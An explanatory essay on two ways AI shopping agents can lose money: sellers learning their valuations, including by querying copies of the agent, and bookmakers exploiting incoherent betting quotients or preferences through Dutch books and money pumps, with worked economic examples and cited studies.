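# Known valuations and incoherence as two sources of loss for AI agents

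## What counts as exploiting an agent?

In economics and decision theory, an agent is anything that makes choices, such as a person, a firm, or a computer program that shops or bets on someone's behalf. A trading partner can profit from what it knows about an agent in two ways. A seller who knows the most a buyer would pay can charge exactly that and keep the whole gain from the trade. If an agent's prices contradict each other, a bookmaker who notices can sell it a set of bets that loses the agent money however things turn out. Only the bookmaker's method requires a flaw in the agent's reasoning.

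Both sources of loss now matter in practice because people let AI agents make purchases for them. Alavi and Nozari (2026), in *When Agents Shop for You*, describe consumers who ask a chatbot to find headphones, compare the offers and complete the purchase. They point out that the main thing a seller doesn't know in any such sale is the most the consumer would pay. A human shopper keeps that number in her head, but if she uses an AI agent, a seller may be able to find it out beforehand by running the same agent many times and recording what it accepts.

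Philosophers usually use "exploit" in a moral sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) defines it as taking unfair advantage of someone, though it adds that we do not condemn a chess player for exploiting a weakness in an opponent's defence. The chess sense is more useful for comparing two sources of loss because it leaves open whether anyone did wrong. In this sense, an exploiter is a party that designs its offers to profit from what it knows about the agent.

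### An example and some terms

If a buyer would pay up to $100 for an item that costs the seller $40 to supply, the buyer's valuation is $100. Economists also call this the reservation price or willingness to pay. The surplus is the valuation minus the seller's cost, here $60. A sale makes the two parties better off by that amount in total, and the price determines only how they split it. At $70 each side gets $30, while at $100 the seller gets all $60.

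A valuation is specific to one buyer or seller in one situation. The Stanford entry describes a hypothetical traveller who needs cash at once after a burglary at her hotel and will sell her phone for $100, though with more time she might have sold it for $1,000. An exploiter therefore has to know what the valuation is at the time of sale.

An agent's acceptance rule is the full description of which offers it takes and which it refuses. For the buyer of a single item, the rule is to accept any price up to $100. *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a test of how well language models (the systems behind chatbots) negotiate, gives the buyer nearly the same rule. The model must never accept a price above its reservation price or reveal its reservation price to the other side. A deal scores the reservation price minus the price paid, and no deal scores zero. An agent that buys many things, swaps some for others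 and places bets has a far longer rule, which includes any contradictions among its valuations.

A betting quotient extends valuation to uncertain events. It is the price, as a fraction of the payout, at which an agent will buy or sell a ticket that pays if the event happens. An agent with a betting quotient of 0.6 on rain tomorrow will buy or sell, for $60, a ticket that pays $100 if it rains.

Coherence is a condition on how all these prices and preferences fit together. The betting quotients must obey the axioms of probability. No quotient can be below zero, anything certain must have a quotient of one, and the quotients on two events that cannot both happen must add up to the quotient on one or the other happening. An agent that puts 0.6 on rain and 0.6 on no rain breaks these rules, because the two quotients should add up to one. Preferences are coherent if a utility function, a single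 numerical scale of better and worse, can represent them. No such scale can represent the preferences of an agent that prefers a pear to an apple, a plum to a pear, and an apple to a plum.

Such contradictions can cost money. A bookmaker can sell the rain bettor a $100 ticket on rain and a $100 ticket on no rain, collect $120, and pay back $100 whatever the weather. A set of bets like this, where the agent accepts each bet but is certain to lose overall, is called a Dutch book. If the fruit trader will pay a little for each swap it likes, it is open to a money pump, a cycle of trades that returns its original fruit after three swaps and leaves it with less money.

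Coherence is a weaker requirement than the word suggests. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) give the example of a forecaster who is certain that all stock prices will rise by exactly 150%. The forecast is absurd, and anyone who knows better can expect to win money betting against it, but it is coherent, so nobody can build a Dutch book against it.

Offline mapping means learning an agent's acceptance rule by questioning copies of it before any real transaction. A seller offers one copy of the $100 buyer a price of $90, which it accepts, and another a price of $110, which it refuses. Offers to a few more copies narrow the range, and the seller then makes the real buyer a single offer of $100. The copies are memoryless if each starts with no record of earlier questions. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023) studies the general case, in which one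 player can give up some of its payoff to simulate another and so learn what the other will do in the actual game.

Andrews and Sarkar's procedure is close to an offline mapping of betting quotients. In the main version of their test, they asked a model for the probability of one event at a time, each in an independent session with no access to the other questions or answers. They then calculated what an arbitrageur could win by betting against all the answers together. They wanted to measure incoherence, and nobody could trade on the answers, but an exploiter could collect betting quotients in the same way.

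### Two measures of loss

Suppose the seller knows the buyer's valuation and charges $100. Has the buyer lost anything?

Compared with not trading, the buyer has lost nothing, because it paid $100 for something worth $100 to it. *TERMS-Bench* would score this deal as zero, the same as walking away. Compared with an even split of the surplus, which would have put the price at $70, the buyer has lost $30.

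The Stanford entry draws the same distinction with the example of a hiker lost in the desert who pays $1,000 for a bottle of water. She is better off than if the seller had never come along, but worse off than she would have been at a fair price. Philosophers call this "mutually beneficial exploitation" and use "harmful exploitation" for dealings that leave the victim worse off than before.

A buyer that knows its own valuation and can refuse to trade will do no worse than the no-trade baseline. *The Limits of Price Discrimination* (Bergemann, Brooks and Morris, 2012) analyzes what can happen when a monopolist learns more about its customers and uses the information to charge different groups different prices. Consumer surplus, the total that buyers gain over not buying, can fall to zero but not below it.

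The even split needs more defence, since the example doesn't show that half is the right share. One argument for it is John Nash's bargaining solution, which picks the price that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over no deal. In the example, that product at price p is (100 − p)(p − 40). It peaks at $70, where it is 30 × 30 = 900, compared with 800 at $60 or $80. This answer assumes that each side values every extra dollar equally. If one side cares more about the first few dollars than about later ones, the product can peak at a different price.

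The even split is a poor standard of fairness. If the desert hiker values her life at $1 million, the sale of the water creates a surplus of about $1 million, and 99.9% of it goes to her. By the even-split standard she is exploiting the man who sold her the bottle, which is hard to believe, and few current theories of exploitation rely on equal division. The philosopher Alan Wertheimer proposed using the price in a hypothetical competitive market instead. If many sellers could supply the item at $40, that price would be close to $40, and the buyer who pays $100 would have lost nearly $60. The even-split loss of $30 is convenient because it can be computed from the valuation and the cost alone, but a different standard of fairness would give a different loss.

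A Dutch book does not raise this difficulty. The agent that bought both rain tickets is $20 poorer than if it had never met the bookmaker. It is also $20 poorer than under an even split of the surplus, because the two tickets together only transfer money from the agent to the bookmaker, so there is no surplus to split.

| What happens | Compared with not trading | Compared with an even split |
|---|---|---|
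| The buyer pays $70 for the item | gains $30 | no difference |
| The buyer pays $100 for the item | no difference | loses $30 |
| The buyer and seller fail to agree | no difference | loses $30 |
| The agent buys both rain tickets for $120 | loses $20 | loses $20 |

Under the even-split measure, the buyer in the failed sale counts as losing $30, even though nobody gained anything. The measure counts missed gains, whoever or whatever caused them. The $100 sale is exploitation only if we add that the seller got the money the buyer missed out on.

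Much of the dispute over which source of loss matters comes from the choice between these baselines. Someone who compares the outcome with not trading will say that a known valuation is harmless and that the agent's coherence is what matters, because the $100 buyer ends where it began while the rain bettor loses money. Someone who compares it with an even split will say that the coherent buyer lost $30 on an ordinary purchase, more than the rain bettor lost through an obvious contradiction. Both calculations are correct. An owner who mainly fears that an agent will drain its account has reason to prefer the no-trade baseline, while one who sent the agent to find bargains will probably care about the missed $30.

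Choosing a baseline does not settle the whole dispute. A seller can take at most the surplus from a sale, which is $60 in the example, while a bookmaker can raise the stakes or repeat the bets until the agent runs out of money or stops accepting. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* points out, an incoherent agent can always prevent a sure loss by refusing to bet.

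### Where the two ideas come from

The analysis of sellers who charge different customers different prices goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou, who distinguished three degrees of discriminating power in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920). A monopolist with first-degree power charges exactly the most the buyer would pay for each unit, which leaves buyers no surplus. With second-degree power, it can set only a limited number of prices, so units worth very different amounts to their buyers sell at the same price. With third-degree power, it sorts customers into groups by some recognisable mark and sets a price for each group.

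Pigou thought that only third-degree price discrimination occurred in real life. The first degree would generally require a separate bargain with every customer, at "enormous cost and trouble", and would allow errors and bribery of the monopolist's agents. Pigou also assumed that customers are many and small, and that they accept any price that leaves them some surplus, because a big seller hardly notices losing one of them and bluffing does not lower the price. He held that when buyers are few and large, theory does not determine the price and the parties have to bargain over it.

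Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti discovered the betting argument independently. According to Gillies, in *The subjective theory*, Ramsey wrote "Truth and Probability" in Cambridge in 1926, but it came out only in 1931, after his death at the age of 26. De Finetti, in Italy, had a complete account of the theory by April 1928 and published first, in 1930. Ramsey died without hearing of de Finetti, and de Finetti probably read Ramsey's paper only after 1937, by which time his own theory was finished.

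Ramsey and de Finetti both used bets to measure how strongly a person believes something. In Gillies's version, a psychologist asks a man to name his betting quotient on an event, and only afterwards chooses the size of the stake and which side of the bet the man gets. If the man knew he would be buying the bet, he would name a low figure, and if he knew he would be selling it, he would name a high one. Because he doesn't know, he has to name the figure he believes. Ramsey mentioned only in passing that someone whose beliefs break the laws of probability could have a book made against him. The term "coherent", for beliefs that can't be exploited in this way, comes from de Finetti's *La prévision* (1937). Both writers used the bookmaker as a device in an argument about belief, and were not trying to protect anyone's money.

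Writers in both traditions also found it hard to learn enough about the other party. Pigou set first-degree discrimination aside partly because bargaining with each customer was too much trouble. Ramsey imagined offering a man options to discover how he ranked all possible courses of the world, a procedure Gillies dismisses as "pure fantasy". Gillies is surely right about people, who get tired, remember what they have already answered, and wonder why someone is asking. A program that an exploiter can copy and restart has none of these defences unless somebody builds them in.

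### The question

If an exploiter knows the whole acceptance rule, does it still matter whether the agent is coherent?

A seller who knows a coherent buyer's valuation takes the entire surplus, so coherence seems to have nothing left to protect. The $100 buyer, for example, has coherent preferences but keeps none of the $60 surplus.

An exploiter who knows the buyer's rule well enough to charge it $100 also knows every contradiction in the rule. Suppose the same buyer has betting quotients of 0.6 on rain and 0.6 on no rain. The exploiter can sell it the item for $100, then sell it a $100 ticket on each outcome for a total of $120, and make $80 instead of $60. The extra $20 is money the buyer already had, whereas the $60 is a gain from the trade that the buyer didn't get to share. How much coherence is worth to an agent whose rule is fully known depends on how large that extra sum can grow.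 It also depends on whether the agent loses the whole $60, since it might be able to keep part of it by refusing some offers on purpose or turning to another seller.

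## How does a seller take all the surplus from a coherent buyer?

A seller can take the whole surplus from a buyer who wants one item by making a single offer at the buyer's valuation, or a cent below it to break the tie. In many purchases, the buyer wants several units and values each extra one less than the one before. First-degree price discrimination also works for these purchases, because the seller prices each unit separately.

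### A buyer who wants several units

Suppose a buyer values a first unit at $100, a second at $80, a third at $60 and a fourth at $40. Economists call such a list a demand schedule. Each unit costs the seller $40 to supply. The first three units are worth $60, $40 and $20 more to the buyer than they cost, so trade can create at most $120 of surplus. The fourth unit is worth exactly its cost and adds nothing.

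A seller that has to charge the same price for every unit faces these options:

| Price per unit | Units sold | Seller's profit | Buyer keeps | Surplus lost on unsold units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 1 | $60 | $0 | $60 |
| $80 | 2 | $80 | $20 | $20 |
| $60 | 3 | $60 | $60 | $0 |
| $40 | 3 or 4 | $0 | $120 | $0 |

The seller's best single price is $80. The buyer pays $80 for a first unit it values at $100, so it keeps $20 of surplus. The third unit goes unsold, although the buyer values it at $20 more than it costs the seller.

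A seller that knows the schedule and can charge a different price for each unit does better. It charges $100 for the first, $80 for the second and $60 for the third. It collects $240, spends $120 supplying the units and keeps the other $120, which leaves the buyer with no surplus.

The seller can get the same result with a single all-or-nothing offer of three units for $240, or $80 a unit, which is the same as the best single price. At an ordinary price of $80, the buyer can stop at two units and keep its $20. Under the all-or-nothing offer it can't stop at two, and the $20 covers the difference between the third unit's $80 price and the $60 the buyer thinks it is worth.

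Another method is a two-part tariff, which combines a fixed fee with a price per unit, as at a shopping club that charges for membership. Here the seller charges $120 to enter and then sells units at their cost of $40. Once inside, the buyer takes three units, worth $240 to it, for $120. That would leave it $120 ahead, but it has already paid that amount to get in. MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture slides on price discrimination give the general formula. If P(s) is the buyer's valuation of the s-th unit, c is the unit cost, and x is the quantity at which P(x) = c, the fee is

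A = ∫₀ˣ P(s) ds − cx.

The integral is the total value of x units to the buyer, and cx is the cost of supplying them. The seller needs to know only this one number, because the buyer works out how many units to take.

All three methods are efficient in the economist's sense that every sale worth making takes place. The quantity sold is the same as under perfect competition, where many sellers would push the price down to $40. The seller's profit is $40 higher than at the single price of $80. Half of the increase is surplus the buyer would have kept at that price, and the other half is new surplus from the third unit.

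The buyer makes no mistake. Its preferences fit one utility function, in which zero to four units are worth $0, $100, $180, $240 and $280, minus whatever the buyer pays. Under the two-part tariff, buying one unit would leave it $60 worse off than buying nothing, two units $20 worse off, and three units no better or worse off. Buying three is therefore as good as any other choice. The buyer's coherence even helps the seller. As long as the buyer's valuations don't depend on how much it has already spent, the seller can add up $100, $80 and $60 and be confident that the buyer will take all three units for $240.

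### What the seller needs besides knowledge

Besides knowing the schedule, the seller needs market power and a way to prevent resale. Without market power, a rival who could supply three units for $150 would undercut the $240 offer. Resale matters when the seller charges customers different prices for the same item. If it sells the item for $50 to a customer who values it at $50, and asks another customer for $100, the first can resell hers to the second for $75. Each customer then gains $25, and the seller loses a $100 sale.

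The seller must also be able to make a final offer. If the buyer turns down three units for $240, the seller could still make $80 by selling them for $200, so a buyer that expects this lower offer has good reason to refuse the first one. Myatt and Rasmusen (2011), in *Posted Prices vs. Haggling*, call the power to make final offers a "hidden assumption" of the standard theory. They argue that without it, a seller who deals separately with each buyer is in a bilateral monopoly, in which each side needs the other and they bargain over the surplus.

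Bargaining can make the seller's knowledge worth very little. An even split of the $120 would give it $60, less than the $80 it could earn by posting one price and refusing to haggle. Myatt and Rasmusen worked out when this happens for a seller with a constant unit cost who gets half the surplus from every buyer. If the demand curve is a straight line, this seller earns the same total profit as an ordinary monopolist charging one price. It earns less if the curve is concave and more if it is convex.

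Finally, the buyer has to accept any price up to its valuation. A buyer with a policy of refusing some prices below its valuation may force the seller to leave it a share of the surplus. Textbooks usually assume acceptance because refusing seems to hurt only the buyer. That is true of a single final offer at a price the seller has already fixed, but less obviously true if the seller studied the buyer's habits before choosing the price.

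### When the seller knows only part of the picture

Subwiki's *First-degree price discrimination* explains that a seller who overestimates a buyer's valuation loses the sale and all of its surplus, while one who underestimates it still makes the sale but leaves the buyer the difference between the valuation and the price. For the single item that costs $40, asking the $100 buyer for $101 forfeits $60 of profit, while asking for $99 forfeits $1.

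An uncertain seller therefore prices cautiously. Suppose it knows only that the valuation is between $90 and $110, with every figure equally likely. Its best price is $90, at which it always sells and earns $50. A price of $100 would earn $60, but only half the time. A buyer with a $100 valuation keeps $10 because the seller can't rule out a valuation of $90.

The seller needs to know the value the buyer will act on, which may differ from what the item is really worth to the buyer. *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (Xie, 2026) models a sale between two AI agents that estimate the item's value from different information. One sets the price and the other decides whether to pay it. If the pricing agent charges its full estimate and the buying agent pays up to its own, they trade only when the seller's estimate is no higher than the buyer's. A seller who correctly judges that an item is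 worth $110 to a customer still loses the sale at that price if the customer's agent values it at $100.

With many buyers, a seller with partial knowledge usually turns to third-degree price discrimination, with one price per group. The 2015 version of *The Limits of Price Discrimination* describes everything that such sorting can achieve. Let u be the surplus that buyers keep in total, π the seller's profit, π* its profit from the best single price, and w* the surplus if every worthwhile sale takes place. Bergemann and colleagues proved that some way of sorting the buyers leads to a given u and π if, and only if,

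u ≥ 0, π ≥ π*, and u + π ≤ w*.

Sorting can't break these limits, as Tekdir (2026) explains in *The Limits of Price Discrimination When the Market Is Unknown*. Buyers never pay more than their valuations, so they can't lose overall. The seller can always ignore what it has learned and charge everyone the old price, so information can't reduce its profit. The two sides also can't share more surplus than exists. More surprisingly, the theorem shows that every division within the limits is possible. Kuwahara (2026), in *A Note on 'The Limits of Price Discrimination'*, found an error in a secondary claim about replacing random prices with one fixed price per group, but the theorem still holds.

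The paper's leading example has equal numbers of buyers with valuations of 1, 2 and 3, and a product that costs nothing to supply. Take 18 buyers, six at each valuation in dollars. The product is worth $36 to them in total, and the seller's information decides who gets that sum:

| How the seller sorts the buyers | Prices | Profit | Buyers keep | Lost on missed sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sorting | $2 | $24 | $6 | $6 |
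| Two groups | $1 and $2 | $24 | $12 | $0 |
| Three groups | $3, $3 and $2 | $24 | $0 | $12 |
| Each buyer separately | $1, $2 or $3 | $36 | $0 | $0 |

The first of the two groups contains all six $1 buyers, two of the $2 buyers and four of the $3 buyers. The seller earns $12 from this group whether it charges $1, $2 or $3, so it loses nothing by charging $1. The second group contains the other four $2 buyers and two $3 buyers, where the best price is $2. Nobody pays more than the original price of $2, and the buyers' total gain doubles from $6 to $12.

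This result relies on the seller choosing the lowest of three equally profitable prices. Moving one $3 buyer from the first group to the second breaks the tie, making $1 the most profitable price in the first group. Profit rises to $25 and the buyers keep $11, so both sides do better than with no sorting.

The three-group row uses the same first group, but the seller now charges it $3, which is just as profitable. The seller splits the other six buyers into two groups. One has one $2 buyer and two $3 buyers and faces a price of $3, and the other has three $2 buyers and faces a price of $2. The seller again earns $24, and the buyers get nothing. We therefore can't tell whether buyers gain or lose just from how much information a seller has or how many groups it uses.

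The $3 buyers in the two-group case do well because the seller can't tell them from the $1 buyers in their group. Once the seller learns each buyer's valuation, it can charge the $3 buyers $3, and its profit rises to $36. A seller that chooses what to find out has no reason to stop at the two groups that benefit its customers. That sorting is more likely to come from a third party that controls the information, such as a platform that decides which consumer characteristics its sellers can use.

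Tekdir shows that if valuations lie between zero and $100 and supply is free, buyers facing a monopolist keep at most $100/e, or about $37, on average. This limit holds for every mix of buyers and every way of sorting them.

Knowing more about buyers' valuations can lead a seller to set prices that leave them better off, until it knows enough to take all their surplus. *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare* (Dubé and Misra, 2023) gives an example with six customers, who have valuations of $1 to $6, and a negligible cost of supply. A single price of $4 earns the seller $12 and leaves the customers a surplus of $3. If the seller can separate the $1 customer, the $2 and $3 customers, and the rest, it charges the three groups $1, $2 and $4. Profit rises to $17 and the customers' surplus rises to $4. If the seller can tell all six apart, it charges each customer their full valuation and earns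 $21.

### A field experiment on personalised prices

Dubé and Misra also worked with ZipRecruiter to test personalised pricing on real customers. ZipRecruiter matches job seekers with employers online and charges the employers a monthly subscription. The study covered small firms, typically with fewer than 50 employees, that had reached the payment page for the first time. The normal price for these firms was $99 a month.

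In the first experiment, in August and September 2015, 7,867 prospective customers each saw one of ten prices, chosen at random, from $19 to $399. Before seeing a price, each customer filled in a form about its business and the job it wanted to fill. Customers had a reason to answer honestly, because ZipRecruiter used the answers to find suitable candidates. Dubé and Misra turned the answers into 133 variables and estimated how each was related to a customer's willingness to pay. They used these estimates to calculate the most profitable single price, $327, and a personalised price for each customer.

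They predicted that, compared with the single price of $327, personalised prices would raise profit per prospective customer by 19%, from $39.01 to $46.57, and reduce total consumer surplus by 25%. 63% of customers would see a price below $327, but most of them would not subscribe, since only about 12% of prospective customers would do so under either scheme. ZipRecruiter had never charged $327. Its existing price was $99, and every personalised price in this calculation was higher than that.

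The average loss was large because some customers faced very high prices. Personalised prices went up to $6,292, and about a quarter of them were above $399, the highest price in the experiment. The estimated 25% loss therefore depends heavily on how the statistical model extends demand to untested prices. ZipRecruiter's managers said they were unlikely to charge more than $499. With prices capped at that level, the predicted gain in profit was 8% and the predicted loss of consumer surplus was only 2%.

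The second experiment, in October and November 2015, tested the capped prices on about 5,300 new small firms. ZipRecruiter charged some of them $99, some $249, and some a personalised price. Revenue per prospective customer was $22.57 at $99, $37.79 at $249, and $41.59 with personalised prices. Personalised prices earned 10% more than the $249 price, although the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.069). The revenues were close to what the model had predicted. The experiment could not check the loss of consumer surplus in the same way, because a purchase shows that a customer was willing to pay the price, but not how much more it would have paid.

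ZipRecruiter's personalised prices fell far short of first-degree discrimination. Dubé and Misra estimated that they would earn only 30% of the profit available to a seller who knew every customer's valuation. They were also less efficient than in the textbook case, because customers lost more than the company gained.

Dubé and Misra then compared 62 schemes that used different combinations of the customers' answers. All 62 left customers as a whole with less surplus than the $327 price did, although in theory sorting can leave buyers better off. The best scheme for customers preserved 87% of their surplus at that price. Using more data did not always leave customers worse off, since a scheme that used all six categories of answers gave them 1.4% more surplus than one that used only three.

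Dubé and Misra doubt that any amount of consumer data would make perfect price discrimination possible. They point out that many of a person's choices remain unpredictable even when a seller has the person's whole purchase history. This is a reason to expect human customers to keep some surplus, but a weaker reason to expect the same of an AI agent whose choices a seller can map offline.

### Has a buyer who gains nothing been exploited?

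The Sling, a website about competition policy, argues that only companies gain when each customer pays her full valuation. But the customer is no worse off than if she hadn't traded, so it can seem odd to say the seller exploited her.

Economists sometimes use the word "exploit" for such cases, though with some unease. In *Price Discrimination*, Armstrong (2006) lists reasons for competition authorities to worry about the practice, the first being that a dominant firm may "exploit" final consumers (quotation marks in the original).

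Besides comparing the sale with no trade or an even split, we can compare it with what the same buyer would have kept if the same seller had not known the buyer's valuations. This comparison requires no theory of a fair price. In the four-unit example, the seller would have charged $80 a unit and the buyer would have kept $20. The seller's knowledge therefore cost the buyer $20, which can reasonably be called a loss from exploitation.

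By this standard, many buyers left with no surplus are no worse off than before. When the seller of the $1, $2 and $3 product learns every valuation, the $1 buyers go from not buying at $2 to buying at $1, and get no surplus either way. The $2 buyers pay $2 in both cases. Only the $3 buyers lose, because each used to pay $2 and keep $1 of surplus. Some of ZipRecruiter's customers would even have gained from personalised pricing, if the alternative was a single price of $327 for everyone.

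However many purchases a coherent buyer makes at its full valuation, it is no worse off than if it hadn't traded, apart from the cost of shopping. If it spends $5 on finding the seller and comparing products, and then pays its full valuation, it ends up $5 worse off than if it hadn't shopped. A buyer that expects this won't shop, so the seller earns nothing. A seller who needs customers to come to it must therefore let them expect to keep at least enough surplus to cover their shopping costs.

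## How does a bookmaker take a sure loss from an incoherent agent?

A bookmaker can leave an incoherent agent worse off than if it had never traded. The rain bettor lost $20 this way, and the bookmaker did not need to know anything about the weather.

An agent loses less when its contradiction is smaller. Suppose its betting quotients are 0.6 on a storm tomorrow and 0.5 on no storm. The bookmaker sells it two tickets for a total of $1.10, one paying $1 if there is a storm and the other paying $1 if there isn't. The agent gets back $1 either way, so it loses 10 cents. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) use the same pair of numbers in *From Prompts to Posteriors* to introduce a test of whether language models contradict themselves. If the quotients added up to less than one, say 0.6 and 0.3, the bookmaker would buy both tickets from the agent for 90 cents and collect $1.

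### The Dutch book theorem and its converse

By the Dutch book theorem, a bookmaker can guarantee a loss for any agent whose betting quotients break the axioms of probability. The proof shows how to construct the bets for a violation of each axiom.

The bookmaker uses three tickets to exploit a violation of additivity, the axiom about events that can't both happen. Let the events be a home win and a draw in a football match. The agent's quotients are x on a home win, y on a draw, and z on "a home win or a draw". Additivity requires z = x + y. Suppose z is smaller than x + y. The bookmaker sells the agent a $1 ticket on a home win for x dollars and one on a draw for y dollars, and buys from the agent a $1 ticket on "a home win or a draw" for z dollars.

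| Result | Agent collects on the tickets it bought | Agent pays on the ticket it sold | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home win | $1 | $1 | $0 |
| Draw | $1 | $1 | $0 |
| Away win | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The result of the match doesn't affect the agent's money, so the agent never recovers the x + y − z dollars it paid at the start. With quotients of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.7, it loses 10 cents. If z is larger than x + y, the bookmaker reverses every bet and the agent loses z − x − y dollars. The storm example is a special case, because "a storm or no storm" is certain and a ticket on it is worth a dollar.

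The bookmaker needs only one ticket to exploit a violation of the other axioms. An agent with a negative quotient will pay the bookmaker to take a ticket, and may then have to pay out on it as well. An agent with a quotient of 0.9 on something certain will sell a ticket for 90 cents and then have to pay out $1.

Some contradictions are harder to spot. Suppose an agent has a quotient of 0.3 on at least 10 centimetres of snow and 0.4 on at least 15 centimetres. The bookmaker sells the agent the 15-centimetre ticket for 40 cents and buys the 10-centimetre ticket from it for 30 cents. Whenever the agent's ticket pays, so does the bookmaker's, so the agent loses at least 10 cents, and it loses $1.10 if the snowfall is between the two depths. Filbry and colleagues also test whether an agent puts different quotients on two descriptions of the same event. If it does, the bookmaker buys the ticket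 under the description with the lower quotient and sells it under the one with the higher quotient.

The loss comes from the combination of bets, so the agent wouldn't notice it by checking each bet separately. By the agent's own quotient, the 60-cent storm ticket has a 60% chance of gaining 40 cents and a 40% chance of losing 60 cents, which averages to zero. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that every bet in these recipes is fair in this sense.

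The theorem alone gives no reason to be coherent, because coherent agents might be open to sure losses too. Alan Hájek makes this point in a book chapter also titled *Dutch Book Arguments*, joking that anyone who breaks the rules of probability will eventually die, as will everyone who obeys them.

Lehman and Kemeny independently proved the converse theorem in 1955. If an agent's quotients obey the axioms, no set of bets at those quotients guarantees it a loss. Coherent quotients come from a probability distribution, and under that distribution each bet has an average payoff of zero. Any finite combination of the bets therefore also averages zero, but a combination that lost money in every outcome would have a negative average.

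The guarantee covers only finite sets of bets and only losses that occur in every possible outcome. An agent with a betting quotient of 0.9 on an event that has already happened can still lose to anyone who knows it happened. The guarantee also depends on what counts as possible. The Stanford entry notes that if the axioms require certainty only about truths of elementary logic, an agent can obey them and still lose by betting against "nothing is both red and green all over".

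### Money pumps

Preferences can contradict each other in the same way as prices. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) describes an academic in 1955 whose dean has three contracts on his desk. Contract A is a full professorship at $5,000, B an associate professorship at $5,500 and C an assistant professorship at $6,000. When the salaries are close, the academic cares more about prestige, and so prefers A to B and B to C. The salary gap between A and C is large enough that the academic cares more about money, and so prefers C to A.

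Suppose the academic starts with contract A and will pay $1 for any swap to a preferred contract. The dean exchanges A for C, then C for B, then B for A, and charges $1 each time. The academic now has A again but is $3 poorer, and the dean can repeat the cycle. Gustafsson's dean charges $20 a swap, but the amount is not essential, because anyone who really prefers one contract to another should be willing to give up something for it, if only a cent.

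Stuart Armstrong's *Money pumping* (2009) distinguishes pumps by whether the exploiter can repeat them at will. A strong pump returns both parties to the same situation apart from the payments, with the same possessions and every lottery still undrawn. The dean's pump is strong, so it can run until the academic runs out of money or has a change of mind. A weak pump leaves the agent in the situation it would have reached without trading, minus the payments, but a lottery may have taken place in the meantime. The exploiter can use a weak pump only once for each such lottery.

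Armstrong proved which preferences allow each kind of pump, assuming that the agent can compare any two options and that its preferences satisfy a technical condition called continuity. Such an agent is immune to strong pumps if and only if its preferences are transitive, meaning that if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C. A transitive agent is also immune to weak pumps if and only if its preferences satisfy independence. This means that if it likes A at least as much as B, it also likes a chance of A at least as much as an equal chance of B, when the alternative outcome is the same in both cases.

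A weak pump works on an agent that prefers a certain $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, but prefers a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. The second pair is the first with every chance divided by four, so independence requires the agent to rank both pairs the same way. Suppose it holds a ticket with a 25% chance of winning $3,000:

1. Before the draw, the exploiter charges $1 for a promise to exchange the prize, if the ticket wins, for an 80% chance of $4,000. The agent now has a 20% chance of $4,000, which it prefers.
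2. If the ticket loses, the agent gets nothing, as it would have without the trade, and is $1 poorer.
3. If the ticket wins, the agent holds an 80% chance of $4,000 and would rather have $3,000. It pays another $1 to swap back, and ends up with the prize it would have won anyway, less $2.

The agent loses either way, but the exploiter has to wait until it gets another such ticket.

An agent can protect itself from the dean's original scheme if it knows all three offers in advance. An academic with this knowledge can see that accepting B at the second step will lead to paying for A at the third. The second offer is therefore a choice between keeping C and ending up with A and less money. The academic prefers C, so they refuse the second offer, and they have paid $1 for a contract that was preferable to the first.

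Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020) showed in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* that looking ahead does not protect an agent from every money pump. In one such scheme, which Gustafsson calls the Upfront Money Pump, the dean first asks for $1 to leave the academic with A and make no more offers. If the academic refuses, the dean will offer B in exchange for A, and if the academic refuses that too, he will offer C in exchange for A. Reasoning backwards, the academic sees that they would prefer C to A at the last step, so the second step is a choice between B and C, and they would choose B. The first step is therefore a choice between A less $1 and B. The academic prefers A even at that price, so they pay $1 to keep a contract they could have kept for free by refusing every offer.

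Accepting the first offer ends the dealings, so the argument doesn't depend on what the academic would do after making a mistake. Gustafsson also shows that a longer series of offers can raise the payment above $1 million if the agent's preferences stay the same as its wealth changes.

### How large is the loss?

The storm bettor lost 10 cents on a pair of $1 tickets and would have lost $100,000 on a pair of $1 million tickets. If the bookmaker can choose any stake, the sure profit against an incoherent agent has no upper limit, so the dollar amount alone doesn't show how incoherent the agent is. For this reason, Filbry and colleagues recorded only whether a model's answers allowed a Dutch book, not how badly they disagreed.

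The alternative is to divide the loss by some measure of the amount at stake. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (*Two Measures of Incoherence*, 1998) divided it by the money that one side or the other has to put up, which gives a rate of loss. The rate depends on the measure chosen. Ten cents is 9% of the $1.10 that the storm bettor paid, but 5% of the $2 combined face value of its two tickets.

Andrews and Sarkar use the second kind of denominator. Their arbitrage profit is the largest profit an exploiter can guarantee when the face values of all its bets add up to at most $1. Let pᵢ be the agent's quotient on event i, and let Mᵢⱼ be 1 if event i happens in outcome j and 0 if it doesn't. Let bᵢ be the number of $1 tickets the exploiter buys on event i, with a negative number for tickets it sells. The arbitrage profit is the largest t for which some choice of bets satisfies

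Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) ≥ t for every outcome j, and Σᵢ |bᵢ| ≤ 1.

The left side of the first condition is the exploiter's profit in outcome j, so t is its worst-case profit. The second condition caps the stakes, because otherwise t would be infinite for every incoherent agent. This problem is a linear program, meaning that its goal and constraints are linear, and widely available software can solve it.

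In the storm example, the exploiter does best by selling half a ticket on each event, so both b's are −½. If the storm comes, the exploiter loses 20 cents on the first half-ticket (it received 30 cents and pays 50) and gains 25 cents on the second. If the storm doesn't come, the exploiter gains 30 cents on the first and loses 25 cents on the second. The profit is 5 cents either way, so the arbitrage profit is 0.05.

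This number also measures how far the agent is from coherence. The nearest coherent quotients to 0.6 and 0.5 are 0.55 and 0.45, a change of 0.05 in each. Andrews and Sarkar prove that the two figures are always equal if distance means the largest change to any single quotient. If coherent quotients exist within 0.05 of the agent's, bets at those quotients would earn the exploiter nothing on average. The agent's actual quotients improve the terms by at most 5 cents per dollar of face value, so the exploiter's average profit is at most 5 cents per dollar, and its guaranteed profit can't exceed its average. Andrews and Sarkar then use the minimax theorem from game theory to show that some set of bets reaches this limit.

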